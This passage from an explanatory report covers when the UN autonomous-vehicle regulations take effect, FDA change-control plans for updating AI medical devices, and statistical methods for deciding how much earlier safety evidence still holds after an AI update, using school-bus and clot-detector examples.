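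Mutual recognition also makes operating conditions more important. If a car does very well in trials in a country where drivers don't have to stop for school buses, those trials provide no evidence of how it behaves in a country where stopping is required. The second country can reasonably recognise the technical tests, but someone still has to check the car against local traffic laws.

### When the two UN regulations take effect

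UN News (2026) reported in June that the rules would enter into force in about a month, but UNECE's François Guichard told AFP he expected them to do so in January 2027. Much of the confusion comes from treating the two instruments as one.

UN Regulation 185 is a new regulation under the 1958 agreement, so it will enter into force unless enough countries object within six months of the official notification (European Commission, 2025). The notification is dated 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026), so the objection period ends in late January 2027, which fits Guichard's date.

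Global Technical Regulation 26 has no such waiting period. All About Industries' *UN Releases Regulations for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reported before the vote that it would take effect as soon as the forum adopted it, so its effective date is 24 June 2026. But members of the 1998 agreement have to put a global regulation into their own law before it binds manufacturers, so it will bind them from different dates in different countries.

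### Pre-agreed changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed way of handling updates. A manufacturer normally needs the FDA's permission before selling an AI device with more than a low risk, and a significant change can require a new application. Repeated applications would be slow for software that the manufacturer expects to retrain often. In 2022, Congress therefore allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and the FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI software in December 2024.

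The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the agreed method and the results meet the agreed criteria.

A plan for the clot detector in Dublin, for example, might allow the vendor to retrain it on scans from the later venous phase, where it missed many clots. The vendor could release the new version only if it found more clots on those scans and performed no worse on others. The plan would not allow the vendor to turn the program into a tumour detector, because that would be a new intended use.

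Data from routine care can show which changes are needed and whether they worked. Under FDA guidance finalised in December 2025, such data can support device applications if they are relevant and reliable. Methods for monitoring AI devices are less settled. In September 2025, the agency asked the public how to measure the devices' performance in real use and detect drift.

AEGIS, a framework published in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2026, addresses the final decision in this process, whether a developer may release an updated model. A higher average score isn't enough to justify release. Suppose an old version finds 90 of 100 clots and a new one finds 93 of the same 100. The new version may have found seven that the old one missed and missed four that the old one found. If neither version were better, a split at least as uneven as seven to four would occur about 55% of the time. Doctors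 should also look at the four new misses, because they may include larger or more dangerous clots.

The decision also depends on the version already in use. Suppose the pass mark for sensitivity is 85%, drift has reduced the current version to 70%, and the update reaches 78%. Rejecting the update for missing the mark would leave patients with the worse version. The hospital might do better to install the update temporarily with closer supervision, or to switch the program off and return to its old routine. A release process that examines only the new version could miss this problem.

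### How much old evidence survives an update

Developers can't repeat every field study after every update, so they have to decide how much of the earlier evidence still applies. A common approach is to keep the evidence for the parts of the software that haven't changed, but this can miss changes in how the whole system behaves. In Waymo's August release, engineers changed how the car predicted other road users' behaviour, and the cars' behaviour around school buses became worse. The feature for keeping out of the way of buses was already there, so a review that looked only for changes to that feature would have kept all the earlier evidence about school buses.

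Another approach is to count old evidence at a discount. Suppose an old version had 40,000 encounters with school buses and no violations, and the new one has had 5,000, also with none. If w is the weight given to each old encounter, the 3/n rule becomes:

Upper limit on the new version's violation rate ≈ 3 / (5,000 + 40,000w)

| Weight given to old encounters | Upper limit per 10,000 encounters |
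|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.67 |

To support a claim of one in 10,000, the team would need a weight of at least 0.625. The formula can't show whether that weight is justified, so the team should choose the weight before calculating what the claim requires. A changed menu on the passenger's screen might justify a weight close to 1, but a weight near 0 would be safer after the introduction of a new prediction method.

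Replay can provide some evidence for the choice. If both versions behave the same way in an encounter, the new one can commit a violation only where the old one would have. This gives a limit that doesn't depend on an arbitrary weight:

New violation rate ≤ old violation rate + share of encounters in which the versions behave differently

Suppose the old version had no violations in 60,000 real encounters, and the new one behaves identically in replays of another 60,000. The old version's violation rate and the rate at which the new version behaves differently then each have an upper limit of 0.5 per 10,000 encounters, so the upper limit on the new version's violation rate is one per 10,000. Each of the two limits has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined limit has at least 90% confidence.

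Most updates will produce some differences. Engineers can review these and ignore harmless ones, such as stopping slightly further from the bus, but should keep counting any that might lead to a violation. With medical software, they need to compare individual results as well as the AUC, for the same reason as when EAGLE's slides went through different scanners.

The method assumes that the replayed encounters resemble future ones and that the simulator reproduces everything that affects the car's decision. The method would also miss the January failure if the replay reused a correct answer from the remote assistant. To cover remote assistance in the safety case, the company would need new evidence about the assistants, including how often they are wrong when a bus is loading children and the car is waiting for a reply.
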